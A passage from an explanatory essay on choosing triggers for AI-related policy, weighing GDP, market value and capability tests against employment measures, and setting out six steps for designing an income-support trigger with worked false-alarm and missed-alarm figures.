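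This precedent is suggestive at best, and Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on it. In the comments on a forum copy of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a reader argued that growth was already speeding up by 1700 and that data for individual countries would be better. Kokotajlo agreed that GDP in the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world GDP, but thought most of the original argument still held.

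A stronger objection is that AI can be useful in far more ways than it can be catastrophic, so some economic effect should appear first. Kokotajlo replies that faster growth might require automating about 30 percent of human tasks, and that AI capable of this might also be able to cause a point of no return. The calculation for wide automation supports his reply, since even 30 percent automation over ten years would leave growth well below 10 percent. But the objection is a good reason to watch AI use and revenue, which could rise long before GDP growth does.

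Regulation could keep even very capable AI from making everyone rich. The forum post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* discusses the claim that governments will prevent AI from transforming fields such as housing and medicine.

Kokotajlo suggests that the market value of leading AI companies is a better indicator than world GDP. Market value is available immediately and reflects what investors expect, but it would also rise sharply in an investment boom even without automation. For decisions about dangerous abilities, direct tests of those abilities are better than either indicator because they can be run before a model is released.

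Outcome measures are still useful if the policy's purpose is to replace lost income, because a measure of lost jobs or pay detects the harm the policy is meant to address. A capability trigger could start payments years before anyone lost work, as in the scenario with slow adoption. Monthly employment figures would arrive within weeks of the losses, which is soon enough for most people with some savings or regular benefits.

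Capability measures can still help governments prepare. *The Iceberg Index* (2025) estimates where AI could automate work, so that American states can plan training and investment before changes appear in unemployment or GDP. If the estimate is wrong, some of the training may be wasted, but the state hasn't committed to years of payments.

### Lost jobs from any cause

An income support policy also has to specify whether it covers all lost jobs or only those lost to AI. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) describes an AI-specific plan from Alex Bores, then a candidate for Congress in New York. The government would pay Americans a dividend if AI "meaningfully displaces" workers, funded by a tax on AI use and public stakes in AI companies. Bores compares the plan to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire.

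ForkLog's *US Proposal for ‘AI Dividends’ to Citizens* lists three signs that would trigger the payments: a prolonged fall in employment, falling wages in particular sectors, and rising AI productivity without new jobs. The first two can easily happen without AI. The third is more specific, but measuring it requires data on AI use that governments mostly lack. Ordinary productivity figures wouldn't be enough, because American output per hour also rose in 2009 while millions of people lost their jobs.

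The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues for improving unemployment insurance instead, which already exists in every state and covers people who lose their jobs, whatever the cause. Predictions about who will lose work are often wrong. A decade ago, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training as radiologists, but radiology jobs have since become more popular than ever. A subsidy for displaced radiologists would have gone to the wrong people.

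Trade Adjustment Assistance in the United States also tied support to a particular cause, by helping workers who lost jobs because of foreign trade. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* criticises the programme's restrictive eligibility rules. Tying support to AI could be even harder to administer. An accountant whose firm closes because customers use free chatbots has lost a job to AI, even if the firm never used AI itself.

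Unemployment insurance has serious gaps, though. Equitable Growth notes that it excludes many recent graduates, part-time workers and freelancers, and that almost three quarters of potentially eligible unemployed people didn't apply, according to a 2022 government report. It was also meant to support people between jobs, not through a permanent fall in the demand for labour. A reader of The Argument's article argues that if AI could do every job, removing the time limit and the job-search and work-history rules would turn unemployment insurance into a universal basic income.

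These gaps justify broader and longer support, but not requiring proof that AI caused the job loss. Someone who can't pay the rent needs the same help whether they lost their job to AI or to a recession. Dynan and colleagues similarly conclude that policies that work across scenarios are especially valuable while AI's effects are so uncertain.

The cause matters more in deciding who should pay, whether to restrict AI, and whether support should be permanent. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* suggests that AI companies commit now to sharing profits if unemployment rises by a certain amount. A government could start benefits immediately and decide later, with better evidence, how much AI companies owe. If it then got the cause wrong, either the companies or the government would pay too much, but people would still receive support.

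### Designing a trigger

Suppose a government wants a trigger that extends income support when many people lose work. It could design one in six steps, each with a drawback.

The first step is to name the decision the trigger is for, which here is whether to extend support after job losses from any cause. Paying for a few unnecessary months would be expensive, but starting late would leave families without an income, so the government should accept more false alarms than missed alarms. A trigger this specific can't also be used to decide when to tax AI companies or restrict a dangerous model, so those decisions need their own triggers.

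The kind of measure depends on the policy it triggers. Safety rules need a measure of capability, a tax on replacing workers needs a measure of use, and income support needs a measure of outcomes. The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job would suit income support. It counts people who have stopped looking for work as not working, and population ageing affects it much less than it affects overall participation. But it leaves out people under 25, who may lose work first, so the government would need a second series for them.

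Layoffs would be a quicker signal, and Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* proposes expanding support automatically when they spike. But companies that use Claude told Anthropic that they were mostly hiring fewer people, not laying off many, and a layoff trigger would miss the drop in hiring.

**3. The law should freeze its definitions.** It should name the exact series, the starting level and the method for linking the series to any replacement. It should also include a worked example, which might have saved Argentina and its investors years in court. For example, the trigger could fire when employment in this age group is 3 percentage points below its level when the law passed. American employment in this age group fell by more than that in 2008–2009 and in 2020, so the government can check how the rule would have worked then.

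Frozen definitions become outdated, and a statistical agency may have to pay to produce an old series alongside a new one.

**4. Triggers need a margin for error.** Early figures often change. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) shows that the estimate of jobs added in September 2026 fell from 60,000 to 3,000 when the November figures came out. A trigger set at fewer than 50,000 new jobs would have fired only after the revision.

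The government could require a three-month average below the threshold, or a fall larger than the survey's usual error. Either rule reduces false alarms but delays the response. Alternatively, the government could start payments on the first figure and, if revisions show that it was wrong, stop them without asking people to return the money.

**5. Require two independent signals or an expert panel.** Suppose two indicators each give a false alarm in 10 percent of years without an event, and each miss 20 percent of real events. If their errors are independent, combining them gives:

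| The trigger fires when | False alarms | Missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen indicator crosses its threshold | 10% | 20% |
| Both do | 1% | 36% |
| Either does | 19% | 4% |

It makes sense to require two indicators to cross their thresholds before taking drastic measures that are hard to reverse, but to accept either one for cheap, temporary help. For example, the government could pay a small benefit when either indicator crosses its threshold and a larger one when both do. GDP and output per hour would be a poor pair because an error in measuring output affects both. Indicators from household surveys and payroll tax records would be a better pair.

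The World Bank's pandemic insurance shows how requiring many conditions can delay a trigger. Devex's *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back* explains that the designers required seven conditions to hold at the same time, when they could have let the insurance pay out early and sometimes unnecessarily. According to Meenan's *The future of pandemic financing*, the seven conditions were not all met until 17 April 2020, about five weeks after the World Health Organization called COVID-19 a pandemic. If seven independent conditions each have a 90 percent chance of holding in time, the chance that all seven do is only 48 percent.

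An expert panel can consider evidence that no formula includes, such as whether a new AI firm has driven older ones out of business. But its members need access to confidential data, pay that doesn't depend on their verdict, and a deadline. A panel is also slower than a formula, so it is better suited to deciding how much AI companies owe than when to start benefits.

**6. Setting review dates and a rule for switching off.** A yearly review would let the government replace an outdated series or correct a threshold. It would also give companies and politicians a regular chance to weaken the rule, and people who depend on the benefits couldn't be sure of keeping them. Delaying any change by a year would reduce both problems but leave known mistakes in place for longer.

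The switching-off rule must not treat the policy's own effects as a recovery. From autumn 2020, extended unemployment benefits ended in 33 American states and territories even though long-term unemployment was still high or rising. California Policy Lab's *Extended Unemployment Benefits Are Being “Turned Off”* (2021) found that they ended because the trigger left out people who had moved to extended benefits. More than 300,000 people were receiving extended benefits when the payments stopped. An employment rate avoids this fault because it doesn't change when people move from one benefit to another.
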